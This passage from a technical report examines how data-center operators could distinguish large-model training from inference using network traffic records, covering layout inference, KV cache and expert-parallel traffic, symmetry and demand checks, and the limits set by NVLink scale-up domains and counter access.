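The method relies on all replicas doing the same work on different data. Cards that serve the same part of the model in different replicas should therefore be busy and idle at the same times.

SkeletonHunter compares the cards by applying a short-time Fourier transform to each one's throughput. A Fourier transform breaks a series into regular waves and gives the strength of each. The short-time version does this for successive stretches of the recording, so it also captures how the pattern changes. A job with ten-second steps would have a strong wave at 0.1 cycles per second and weaker ones at multiples of that frequency. All the job's cards would share these frequencies, but the strengths would vary with the shape of each card's traffic. Liu and colleagues tried two other transforms and chose this one because it could follow changes over time with the least computation.

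A hierarchical clustering algorithm then groups cards with similar results. Since measured traffic is never perfectly regular, the system also imposes some rules on the groups. If there are *N* cards in *k* groups, group *i* contains *n*ᵢ cards, and the average group size is *n̄*, the algorithm tries to minimize the variance in group size:

σ² = (1/*k*) × Σ(*n*ᵢ − *n̄*)²

It does so under two constraints:

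- *N* must be divisible by *n̄*, rounded to the nearest whole number.
- No group may contain two cards from the same server.

The groups should be equal in size because each part of the model occurs exactly once in every replica. The constraint on servers assumes that the GPUs in one server belong to the same replica and hold different parts of the model, as they do in the example job.

The correct answer for the example job is 32 groups of 64 cards. The eight cards in a server have almost identical traffic, so clustering on traffic alone would tend to produce four groups of 512, one for each pipeline stage. Each group of 512 covers 64 servers, and no group may contain two cards from one server, so the algorithm has to split each into at least eight groups. The group size of 64 is the data parallelism, and dividing 2,048 by 64 gives 32 for tensor parallelism times pipeline parallelism. The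 divisibility constraint helps less, since it would rule out a group size of 60 but not 32 or 128.

Finally, SkeletonHunter orders the pipeline stages by their time shifts, because the same burst of traffic occurs at a slightly different time in each stage. If an analyst counts four stages in the example job, the remaining factor of 8 must be tensor parallelism.

One-second readings make it difficult to work out the order of the stages. In the example job, the gradient bursts of neighbouring stages are only about 0.2 seconds apart, so all four often fall within the same reading. A long recording could still reveal their order if the boundary between readings fell at a different point in each training step. If every step lasted exactly ten seconds, the boundary would always fall at the same point and a longer recording would not help. Steps on Alibaba's platform typically take about 30 seconds,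 and the gaps between stages' bursts may be longer there.

The direction of the sequence can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues write that the first stage has its burst before the second, but the gradient bursts in the example job run from the last stage to the first. An analyst who relied on these bursts would know which stages were neighbours but might confuse the beginning of the model with the end.

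### How well the layout inference has been tested

Over six months, SkeletonHunter detected 4,816 network failures. It caught 99.3% of the known failures (recall), and 98.2% of its alarms were correct (precision). It also identified the faulty component with 95.7% accuracy. These figures measure fault detection, and Liu and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy for the inferred layouts.

The high recall is some evidence that the layouts were good. If they had often left out connections that customers were using, the system would not have tested those connections and would have missed failures on them. However, Liu and colleagues relied on users' feedback to count missed failures, and users may not have reported them all. Layouts with extra connections would also have produced high recall, but the inferred layouts can't have had very many, because a round of tests for 2,048 cards took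 25 seconds with the inferred layout and 241 seconds with a simpler list of every pair of cards in the same position in different servers.

A roughly correct layout is enough to find faults, but estimating a model's size requires a more accurate one. If the system found a data parallelism of 32 in the example job instead of 64, the analyst would conclude that each replica used 64 GPUs instead of 32. The analyst would then multiply the share of the model on each GPU by 64 and get twice the model's actual size.

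Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred layout may be wrong when a customer is only debugging a model or communication software, or uses a new form of parallelism. They expect the method to work for expert parallelism but don't report testing it separately. They suggest checking that an inferred layout still matches the traffic before using it.

Outsiders can't easily test how well a layout can be inferred. SkeletonHunter's code is still under internal review, according to its project page, and its sample data contains the results of test messages but not the throughput readings needed to infer a layout. A dataset from Zhejiang Lab may be more useful because it combines records of language model training with traffic data from the cluster's network.

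### Measuring traffic in microseconds

More detailed measurements could separate operations that merge in one-second readings. The program for ASPLOS 2026, a computer systems conference, lists a paper on this by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, *Fine-grained and Non-intrusive LLM Training Monitoring via Microsecond-level Traffic Measurement*. Three of its authors filed a patent application in February 2026 describing a method in some detail.

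*Large model training monitoring method and system based on flow measurement* (Tian, Meng and Xiao, 2026) proposes measuring traffic on the network card. The card counts the bytes in each flow. When a flow exceeds a set volume within a set time, a small processor on the card starts recording how much data the flow carries in successive short time windows. The card saves memory by not keeping detailed records of minor flows and by deleting its records of flows that have become inactive.

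Software then matches the measurements to collective operations by volume. If it expects an all-reduce in which each GPU sends 8.6 GB, as in the example job, it adds up the data from successive windows until the total reaches 8.6 GB. It takes the first and last of these windows as the start and end of the operation. This also gives the transfer speed in each window, which can reveal a slow GPU when start and end times alone can't.

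However, the method needs information from inside the job to predict the volume. It intercepts calls to the communication library to identify the type of operation and the machines involved, and it calculates the volume from the training configuration. The customer doesn't have to change any code, but the operator needs access to the customer's software environment. An operator who rents out whole machines usually doesn't have that access and would have to guess the volume. If the example job used 32-bit gradients, an analyst who expected 8.6 GB would conclude that the operation had finished when it was only halfway through.

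An operator with access to the job has easier ways to identify training. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a system that Tencent has used for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. The system times the forward pass, backward pass, optimizer update and communication, and records each operation on the GPU, while slowing training by less than 2%. A record of backward passes and optimizer updates is direct evidence of training, so the operator would have little need to infer it from network records.

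### Inference groups would also look like jobs

LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter both run on platforms that their operators know are used for training. They assume that a job is training and work out its structure. Their results don't show how well an analyst could distinguish training from inference in a data center that hosts both.

A customer might serve one very large model from four servers. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) notes that inference with tensor parallelism requires collective operations at every layer, so the GPUs would constantly exchange data across the fabric. LLMPrism's first two steps would group them into a job of 32 GPUs. This grouping is correct because the GPUs are working together, but it isn't evidence of training.

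LLMPrism's rule labels each connection as either pipeline parallel or data parallel. If the number of tokens in each of an inference service's transfers depends on what users ask, the flows will have many different sizes, and the rule will label the connection data parallel. An analyst who trusted this label would wrongly conclude that the service was synchronizing gradients.

SkeletonHunter has a similar weakness. A clustering algorithm will find groups in almost any data, and the constraints push those groups toward sizes that are plausible for a training layout. Servers that receive equal shares of users' requests may also have similar traffic, even though they exchange nothing with each other.

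The inferred layout can still serve as a prediction to test. If two GPUs are data-parallel partners, they should exchange the same amount of data in every step, and all the other pairs in their group should do so at about the same time. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity to find faulty network links. It measures the total volume per step, which stays the same even when some machines start late. In its simulations of a network with 32 lower-level switches, a change from the expected volume was enough to identify a single link that was corrupting 1.5% of its data.

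Krebs and colleagues also calculate how failed links change byte counts on networks that spread each connection over several paths. If a pair of machines sends *D* bytes through *s* upper-level switches, and failed links make *f* of those switches unusable for that pair, each remaining switch carries *D*/(*s* − *f*) bytes. With 16 upper-level switches, as in the simulations, each would carry 0.54 GB of an 8.6 GB transfer. If one became unusable, the count at each of the others would rise to 0.57 GB, even though the job had not changed. Counting bytes at the network card avoids this error.

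FlowPulse needs the customer's cooperation because the communication library has to tag the packets in each synchronization. Without tags, an analyst would have to use a reconstructed timeline to find where each step begins and ends, then check whether traffic volumes repeat from step to step. An inference service with changing demand would probably fail this test, but one that processes identical batches around the clock might pass.

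## Ruling out inference

An inference service has no gradients to synchronize, and some services send very little data between servers. Others send far more than the example job does. The difference comes mostly from how engineers divide the model among machines.

### What a serving system sends

The table shows the data per token for a service that runs the example job's 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers with tensor parallelism of 8. The KV cache figure assumes eight sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers wide, as in Meta's Llama 3 70B. The example model is dense and has no experts, so the last row is for DeepSeek-V3 instead.

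| Traffic | Data per token | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | About 4 bytes | Between users and the service |
| Pipeline-parallel activations | 33 KB per boundary between stages | From one stage to the next |
| KV cache transfer | 328 KB | From prefill to decode machines |
| Tensor-parallel all-reduces | 4.6 MB per GPU | Among the GPUs that share each layer |
| Expert-parallel all-to-all | 10 MB | Between GPUs that hold different experts |

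The tensor- and pipeline-parallel figures come from formulas that Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, derived and then checked on vLLM, an open-source serving program. Each layer needs only the two all-reduces of the forward pass, and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into arrays of numbers, needs one more. For a request with *S*ₚ prompt tokens and *S*d output tokens, each GPU sends:

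(2*L* + 1) × (*S*ₚ + *S*d − 1) × *h* × *b* × 2(*t* − 1)/*t* + *S*d × (*v*/*t*) × *b*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *h* the width of the array that represents a token, *b* the bytes per number, *t* the degree of tensor parallelism and *v* the size of the vocabulary. The formula subtracts one token because the service never feeds the last output token back into the model. The second term, which is small, covers the scores for possible next tokens.

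With *p* pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, the total is:

(*p* − 1) × 2 × (*S*ₚ + *S*d − 1) × *h* × *b*

The factor of 2 is there because vLLM passes two arrays per token from stage to stage. If the service also uses tensor parallelism, each GPU sends only its share of these arrays.

Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a 128-token prompt and had it generate 128 tokens. Prefill took 65 all-reduces of 1 MB each, and decode took 8,255 of 8 KB each, as the formula predicts. Decode used 127 times as many operations as prefill but moved about the same number of bytes. A busy server processes many requests together, which makes the decode messages larger. With 256 requests at once, each decode all-reduce for the 70-billion-parameter model would carry about 4 MB, much less than the 134 MB of a pipeline transfer in the example job.

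Tensor parallelism across servers can slow decode badly, because decode has to wait for each of these small exchanges. When Xu and colleagues moved a 3-billion-parameter model from four GPUs in one server to eight GPUs across two, the time per output token rose from about 0.9 to 11.6 milliseconds. But pure tensor parallelism was the fastest of the methods they compared for running a 13-billion-parameter model across two servers, so an analyst can't assume that this traffic always stays on NVLink.

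Starting a server also causes traffic, because the server has to load the model's weights from storage or another machine. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the weights take up 140 GB. A service that adds servers at busy times will repeat this transfer every day.

### KV cache transfers

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, so many large services run them on separate machines. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, give Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot as one example. The prefill machine has to send each request's KV cache to a decode machine, which can then generate the reply. The size of the cache is:

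2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, and a KV head is one set of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. For a 100,000-token prompt, the Llama cache is about 50 GB, and sending it fills a 400-gigabit link for about a second.

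A single KV cache transfer can closely resemble a gradient burst. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) used records of 4,300 sessions with coding agents, in which the median step had a context of 66,700 tokens, only 1,100 of them new. For a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, the cache for that whole context is 21.9 GB, or 5.5 GB per GPU. A 400-gigabit network card needs at least 0.11 seconds to send one GPU's share, while the example job's gradient burst takes 0.17 seconds.

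The volume also depends on how the service assigns requests to machines. If the chosen decode machine already holds the cache for part of the conversation, the prefill machine only has to send the rest. *NetKV* (2026) gives this amount as the full cache size × (1 − cached tokens/total tokens). In the coding example, a decode machine that had kept the earlier context would receive 0.36 GB instead of 21.9 GB. But Yoon and Yu report that Kimi's and DeepSeek's systems choose a decode machine by load at every turn and send it the whole cache. Two services with the same users and model could therefore differ sixtyfold in this traffic.

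Newer models need smaller KV caches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further large reduction. Services can also store the cache in fewer bits. A threshold based on today's KV traffic would soon be out of date.

### The two-node experiment

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) contains the most direct published comparison of training and inference traffic. The comparison is part of a proposal to limit the bandwidth between a data center's machines in order to verify that it isn't training large models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers with two A100 GPUs each and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link between them. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a small mixture-of-experts model,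 both fully sharded across all four GPUs. For inference, they ran one text model, one image generator and one video generator. Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and they mostly compared five-minute averages.

Training traffic between the servers averaged 1 to 3 GB a second. Text inference averaged about 10 KB a second, roughly 100,000 times less. Image generation peaked near 700 KB a second at one request every two seconds, or 1.4 MB per request, which is a plausible size for an image file. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed an alert for traffic above 1 MB a second. Loading a model briefly exceeded that rate, so the rule would need an exception for model loading.

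The text model, Llama 2 70B, ran on a single server. Its weights take up 140 GB and just fit in the 160 GB of combined memory on the server's two GPUs. The traffic between servers therefore consisted of requests and replies, with none of the model's internal traffic.

The formulas of Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the network traffic if the model had spanned both servers. Suppose it received one request every two seconds, with about 1,000 tokens in the prompt and reply together. Split into two pipeline stages, it would have sent about 16 MB a second from one server to the other, 16 times the proposed alert level. With tensor parallelism across all four GPUs, each server would have sent about 2 GB a second, the same as in training.

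Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production services often spread a model over many servers and that they don't know whether any of these services would violate their assumption. DeepSeek's published figures suggest that at least one would.

### An inference service that sends more than a training job

In early 2025 DeepSeek described how it served DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model R1, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures. A decode unit had 18 servers with eight H800 GPUs each. In every mixture-of-experts layer, the router chose eight experts per token from a pool spread over all 144 GPUs. Each server produced about 14,800 output tokens a second.

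The all-to-all traffic for one token is:

7,168 numbers × 8 experts × 3 bytes × 58 layers = 10 MB

The 3 bytes cover both directions, because tokens travel to the experts as 8-bit numbers and the results return as 16-bit numbers, according to Zhao and colleagues. Their calculation uses nine experts and 61 layers, but both figures are slightly too high for this deployment. The ninth expert processes every token, and DeepSeek put a copy of it on every GPU, so reaching it uses no network traffic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) points out that three of the 61 layers are dense.

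At 14,800 tokens a second, each server would send about 148 GB a second and receive the same amount. If the experts are spread evenly, one in 18 of these exchanges stays inside the server, which leaves about 140 GB a second to cross the network in each direction. The server's eight network cards can send 400 GB a second in total, so the result is physically plausible.

Gradient synchronization in the example job averages 8 × 8.6 GB every ten seconds, or about 7 GB a second per server. The inference service sends 20 times as much. The real ratio may be lower, because software can send just one copy of a token to a server that holds several of its experts. Even if that halved the traffic, the service would still send ten times as much, so volume alone can't distinguish training from inference.

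Other deployments produce comparable traffic. In LMSYS's reproduction on nine H100 servers, decode reached about 22,300 tokens a second per server, or nearly 200 GB a second by the same arithmetic. A post by the vLLM team reports 2,200 tokens a second per H200 GPU, or roughly 175 GB a second per server before deducting traffic to local experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to six experts in each of 61 layers, which is still 7.9 MB per token.

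The same family of models can also produce almost no traffic between servers. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) includes a setup that runs the model on a single server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) describes expert parallelism on a 72-GPU rack, where NVLink can carry the exchanges between GPUs without the operator's switches recording them.

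All-to-all traffic is not a sign of inference, because training also produces it when a model's experts are spread over many GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model with its experts spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

### Checking whether replicas exchange data

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's underlying argument is still good because it concerns copies of a model, or replicas, rather than servers. Replicas have to synchronize every update during training but not during inference. The useful measurement is therefore the traffic that leaves a replica, whether the replica occupies one server or 18.

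A service that exchanges only requests and replies with the outside needs very little external traffic. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* includes an estimate, produced with an AI research tool, for a 72-GPU rack serving a model with 6 trillion parameters. At full load the rack reads about 450,000 tokens a second, which at four bytes each is 1.8 MB a second of raw text, or 5 to 6 MB with encryption and formatting. Requests with many images could raise this to 30 to 60 MB a second. Outgoing traffic would be 1 to 2 MB a second for text and perhaps 10 MB for services that return long lists of numbers, such as those used in search. Lucid Computing proposes a limit of 125 MB a second in each direction, about twice the worst case.

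In the example job, a replica of 32 GPUs sends 28 GB of gradients a second to the other replicas. This is more than 200 times Lucid Computing's limit, even though the replica has fewer than half as many GPUs as the rack.

So the analyst should first work out which machines form each replica, using the grouping methods described earlier, and then look for traffic between replicas. If the customer served the 70-billion-parameter model on all 2,048 GPUs, with one copy per server, the records would show 256 servers exchanging data with users but not with each other. If the customer were training the model, traffic would link all 256 servers.

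This pattern does not hold when prefill and decode run on separate machines. If the rack in Lucid Computing's estimate did only prefill, at 450,000 tokens a second, and sent its KV caches to another rack, it would send about 32 GB a second even with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's. That is more than the gradient traffic of one replica in the example job. If any prefill unit can send to any decode unit, the whole service will also look like one connected job.

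The pattern of connections can still help distinguish inference from training. In inference, KV caches go from prefill units to decode units, and prefill units would normally exchange little data with each other. In training, gradient synchronization connects machines that do the same work.

Shared KV caches also make this pattern less clear. Many services save caches so that later requests with the same opening text can reuse them. *SmartGen* (2026) cites reuse rates of 60% to 90% for services with long contexts. If the caches are in a common store on the GPU servers, any server may read what another wrote. *Lynx* (Han, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a cache from remote storage can take as much bandwidth as moving it from prefill to decode.

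In one day, DeepSeek's service reused 342 billion input tokens from caches on disk. At 70 KB per token, reading them would move 24 petabytes, an average of 1.2 GB a second for each server in use. An operator that can identify its storage servers can exclude this traffic, but traffic from caches on the customer's own machines is harder to separate.

Expert parallelism can also make inference look like training. In DeepSeek's decode unit, each of the 144 GPUs has its own copy of the attention layers, and only the experts are divided among them. An algorithm that looks for groups of GPUs doing the same work could mistake these for 144 training replicas. The GPUs exchange a great deal of data, but it consists of tokens and results, not gradients. They normally exchange it only within their unit, so a customer with many such units would appear as many separate groups of 144 GPUs.

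A lack of traffic between replicas doesn't rule out training. A customer may be training many small models separately, or one model on a single replica. Training that rarely synchronizes may also show no such traffic for long periods.

### Checking for a fixed period

If replicas do exchange data, the analyst can check whether the exchange repeats at regular intervals. The example job sends the same number of bytes every ten seconds, whatever text it is processing. KV cache transfers happen when users send requests, and their sizes vary with the length of the conversation.

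Decode also has a rhythm, but it is usually much faster. DeepSeek's service produced 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. If each step produces one token, a step takes just under 50 milliseconds and contains 116 all-to-all exchanges, one about every 0.4 milliseconds. In one-second readings this looks like a steady flow, whereas the example job's gradient bursts stand out. The volume of the exchanges also changes with the number of active requests, but the rhythm can continue when demand falls, because a GPU without requests still has to take part. The vLLM team describes how such GPUs run dummy passes to stay in step.

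Services also have slower cycles that look more like training. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so services rearrange them from time to time. vLLM does this at a set interval, and it can move weights between GPUs. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters are in its experts, and each GPU in the decode unit holds about 5 GB of expert weights. A complete rearrangement could therefore send several gigabytes to every GPU at once, at regular intervals. But the amount would depend on how many experts moved, whereas a gradient burst is the same size every time.

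Batch inference is harder to rule out. A customer who processes a large dataset can group prompts of equal length and request replies of equal length. Each batch then produces about the same traffic and takes about the same time, and the cycle may well last ten seconds. A training job's period is also harder to find in coarse records when the model is small, because its steps can be shorter than a second, or when full sharding spreads the job's traffic over the whole step.

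### Checking for symmetry

In gradient synchronization, every GPU sends as much as it receives, and all members of a group send the same amount. A KV cache transfer goes only from the prefill machine to the decode machine. Model loading is also one-way, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note.

Traffic between pipeline stages is especially useful for ruling out inference. In training, the gradients sent back are the same size as the activations sent forward, so traffic between neighbouring stages is equal in both directions, whereas in inference almost nothing flows back. An hour's total for each direction is enough to show this difference, even if the counters are far too slow to show individual transfers.

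This check fails for tensor and expert parallelism. The all-reduces in tensor-parallel inference are as symmetric as those in training. In DeepSeek's decode unit, every GPU both sends out tokens and hosts experts for other GPUs' tokens, and the service tries to balance load across GPUs, so each should send and receive similar amounts of data over a few seconds. A one-way flow is therefore stronger evidence of inference than a symmetric flow is of training.

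### Checking whether traffic follows demand

Inference load follows user demand, so the analyst can look for a daily pattern. On the day DeepSeek reported on, its service used 278 servers at the peak and about 227 on average. A pretraining job doesn't depend on user demand, so its load should not fall when users are asleep.

The analyst has to compare the total traffic of all the customer's servers across the day, because a service may respond to lower demand by switching off some servers and keeping the rest just as busy. The record should cover at least a few days, so that a single outage or product launch doesn't look like a daily cycle. A service with customers around the world may have only a weak cycle, and one with a long queue of requests may have none.

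Batch inference usually fails this check completely. A company that is labelling documents, writing synthetic training data or generating rollouts for reinforcement learning can run its GPUs at a constant load for weeks. The best evidence is again the lack of traffic between replicas, but it disappears if the customer uses wide expert parallelism with shared KV caches, because the traffic may then be heavy, steady, symmetric and connected across the whole cluster. To rule out training in that case, the analyst would need evidence from other records, or measurements detailed enough to show that there is no recurring, equal-sized exchange between replicas.

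Training can also increase when user demand falls. At night, DeepSeek used fewer servers for inference and gave the spare ones to research and training. The same server could therefore serve users at noon and train a model at midnight, while the customer's total GPU use hardly changed. An average over a full day would mix the two, so the analyst should classify each server over periods of an hour or less.

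## Allowing for traffic inside servers and racks

The checks so far depend on traffic that crosses the scale-out fabric. GPUs in the same scale-up domain exchange data over separate links, so a job that fits in one domain may hardly use the fabric. On H100 machines, a domain has only eight GPUs, too few for a large job. Newer domains have 72 GPUs or more, and some have thousands.

### What NVLink carries

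NVLink lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly. In an H100 server, the GPUs connect through four switch chips called NVSwitches. According to NVIDIA's *Fabric Manager* guide (2025), each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, with four or five going to each switch. Each connection carries 25 gigabytes a second, so the 18 together carry the 450 gigabytes a second mentioned earlier.

When two GPUs combine partial results, the data goes from one GPU's memory through an NVSwitch to the other's. It never reaches a network card, so port counters in the fabric and flow records don't include it, and packet mirroring can't copy it.

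Tensor parallelism accounts for about 97% of the bytes in the example job, and all of that traffic stays inside the servers. The engineers have little choice, because the 601 GB that each GPU sends per step takes 1.3 seconds over NVLink but would take 12 seconds through a 400-gigabit network card, which is longer than the whole step.

An analyst can still recognize the example job, because its gradient synchronization crosses the fabric. Only a job that fits in one server could avoid the fabric entirely, and eight H100s would do 0.4% of the example job's computation in the same time.

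### Domains of 72 to 9,600 processors

In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the domain is a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 GPUs can communicate over NVLink by default, and InfiniBand connects one rack to another. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism on NVL72* gives the combined bandwidth of the rack's NVLink connections as 130 TB a second. The next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs and is now in full production. NVIDIA lists its bandwidth as 216 TB a second, while StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives 260 TB a second.

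Huawei's domains, which it calls SuperPoDs, are larger. Huawei gives a maximum of 1,024 processors, or NPUs, for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, although it had announced 8,192 in September 2025. The system is in commercial use, and TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) says cloud rentals start on September 30 in China and November 30 in other countries.

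Huawei (2026) has also launched the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 NPUs. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the first version of its chip is due in the first quarter of 2027, so the Atlas 960E will probably not be in use before then.

The largest domain is Google's. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, which Google designed mainly for pretraining. The chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and data passes from chip to chip. TPU 8i, a separate version for inference and post-training, has up to 1,024 active chips in a domain.

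| Domain | Processors | Link bandwidth per processor, both directions | Processor memory in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.9 TB/s | 0.64 TB |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 13.5 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.0 TB/s | 20.7 TB |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1,024 | 1.7 TB/s | 98 TB |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | Roughly 1.2 TB/s | 1,000 TB |
| TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 2.4 TB/s | 2,070 TB |

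The bandwidth figure for the Atlas 960E is an estimate based on its 5,500 optical units, each carrying 7.2 terabits a second. The actual bandwidth is lower if every link needs a unit at both ends.

NVIDIA plans larger domains too. heise online's *Kyber Rack* describes a system with up to 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, due from the second half of 2027. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports plans for domains of 576 and 1,152 GPUs that span several racks.

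### The largest run that fits in one domain

Memory sets the first limit. The usual 16 bytes per parameter include two for a 16-bit copy of the weights and two for the gradients, and software that avoids storing one of these needs only 14. The 13.5 TB in a GB200 rack is therefore enough for:

- 13.5 TB / 16 bytes = 844 billion parameters
- 13.5 TB / 14 bytes = 964 billion parameters

These figures don't include memory for activations. If activations and buffers take a quarter of the memory, the range falls to about 630 to 720 billion parameters. Lucid Computing also considers training recipes with 8-bit numbers that need only 8 bytes per parameter, and moving part of the training state to the memory of the rack's ordinary processors. Either would roughly double the limit.

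Time sets the second limit. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives a Blackwell GPU, the type in a GB200 rack, a peak of 5 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 34% utilization, as in the example job, one rack would perform in 90 days:

72 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds = 9.5 × 10^23 operations

In 16-bit arithmetic it would perform half as many, about 9% of the example job's 5.4 × 10^24.

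Lucid Computing's estimate of a rack's speed implies a peak twice as high as this one. It appears to use the "sparse" rate, which a chip can reach only if half the numbers in certain arrays are zero. Ordinary pretraining doesn't meet that condition, so an analyst should look for the dense rate on a data sheet.

For a dense model, time is the tighter limit. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so in 90 days the rack could train the 844-billion-parameter model on fewer than 200 billion tokens. That would be enough for a large fine-tuning job but far too little for pretraining. In the same time, it could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens, a plausible pretraining run.

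A mixture-of-experts model makes better use of the memory, because each token needs only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would take 10.7 TB, which fits in one GB200 rack. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 34% of the 8-bit peak, this would take one GB200 rack about 310 days and one Vera Rubin rack about 90 days. DeepSeek's run reached only about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, judging by the GPU hours in its technical report. At 17%, the Vera Rubin rack would need six months.

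The table applies the same assumptions to each domain: 16 bytes per parameter, no memory set aside for activations, and throughput at 34% of the dense 8-bit peak. The last column gives the time needed to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

| Domain | Largest model in memory | Operations in 90 days | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
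| H100 server | 40 billion parameters | 4 × 10^22 | 59 years |
| GB200 NVL72 | 840 billion | 9.5 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1.3 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 63 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6 weeks |
| TPU 8t superpod | 130 trillion | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6 days |

The number of processors is a poor guide to the size of the run. An Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 14 times as many processors as a Vera Rubin rack but performs fewer 8-bit operations. Gupta and Mugazambi give only a 4-bit rate for the TPU, so the TPU figure assumes that 8-bit arithmetic runs at half that rate. Even at much lower utilization, a single superpod could pass the EU threshold within weeks.

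### What still crosses the fabric

A job that spans several racks has to synchronize gradients between them. Eleven GB200 racks have about the same 16-bit speed as the example job's 2,048 H100s. Suppose the customer moves the job to these racks, keeps each replica within one rack and adds up the gradients inside each rack before exchanging them with the others. The gradients occupy 140 GB, so each rack sends:

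140 GB × 2 × (11 − 1)/11 = 255 GB per step

This comes to 3.5 GB for each of the rack's 72 network cards, compared with 8.6 GB per card in the original job. The total for all the racks is 2.8 TB per step, about a sixth of the original 17.6 TB. The pipeline transfers disappear from the fabric, which makes the remaining bursts easier to recognize. But an analyst who used the formula for H100 servers without allowing for the larger domain would underestimate the model's size.

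The same applies to TPUs on a larger scale. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that each TPU 8t chip has 19.2 terabits a second of bandwidth inside the superpod and 400 gigabits a second outside it, a ratio of 48 to 1. Google's scale-out fabric, Virgo, can connect about 14 superpods, and synchronization between them would have to cross that fabric.

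A training job inside one rack uses the outside network mainly to read training data and save checkpoints. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model would process about 290,000 tokens a second, which is about 1.2 MB of text at four bytes per token. A rack serving users can receive about the same amount, so incoming volume alone is not enough to distinguish training from inference.

Outgoing traffic is more useful because a busy inference service sends replies continuously, while a training job should send little between checkpoints. Monitoring only the compute fabric would miss this traffic. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 72 compute-fabric cards in a GB300 rack (a later version of the GB200) and 18 separate cards for storage, customer and management traffic. Data, replies and checkpoints pass through those 18 cards.

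### Who can read the NVLink counters

NVLink hardware has its own counters, but whether the operator can read them depends on how it rents out the machines. On H100 servers, a program called Fabric Manager configures the NVSwitches. A customer who rents a bare-metal server, with no operator software between them and the hardware, normally controls Fabric Manager too.

The NVIDIA guide describes several ways to set up virtual machines. With full passthrough, the operator hands both GPUs and switches to the customer's virtual machine. The operator can then run monitoring software inside that machine, which requires the customer's cooperation, or query the chips through a separate management connection. The guide describes that connection as a way to monitor errors, so the operator would have to check whether it also provides byte counts. Shared NVSwitch, the arrangement NVIDIA recommends, gives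 the operator the best access because a trusted virtual machine manages the switches and customers can't see them.

In GB200 racks, the NVLink switches are in separate trays. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Power On and Bring Up* shows that these trays have their own administrator login and management network. The control and telemetry programs run on the switches, so an operator who keeps the login can monitor NVLink even if the customer has full control of the servers. An operator who gives the customer the whole rack, switches included, may lose that access.

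NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation v0.9.02-PS Level* lists port counters for GPUs, processors and switches, as well as "reduction counters". These presumably count sums that the switches perform during collective operations. They could help find all-reduces, but tensor-parallel inference uses all-reduces too.

Operators don't necessarily store the telemetry available to them. The sample counters listed in NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation* mostly track errors and discarded packets, and the dashboard metrics in *High-Speed Fabric Management* count healthy GPUs, ports and switches instead of bytes. An operator who wants to classify workloads should record byte counts every second or so, because a daily total would not show the training cycle.

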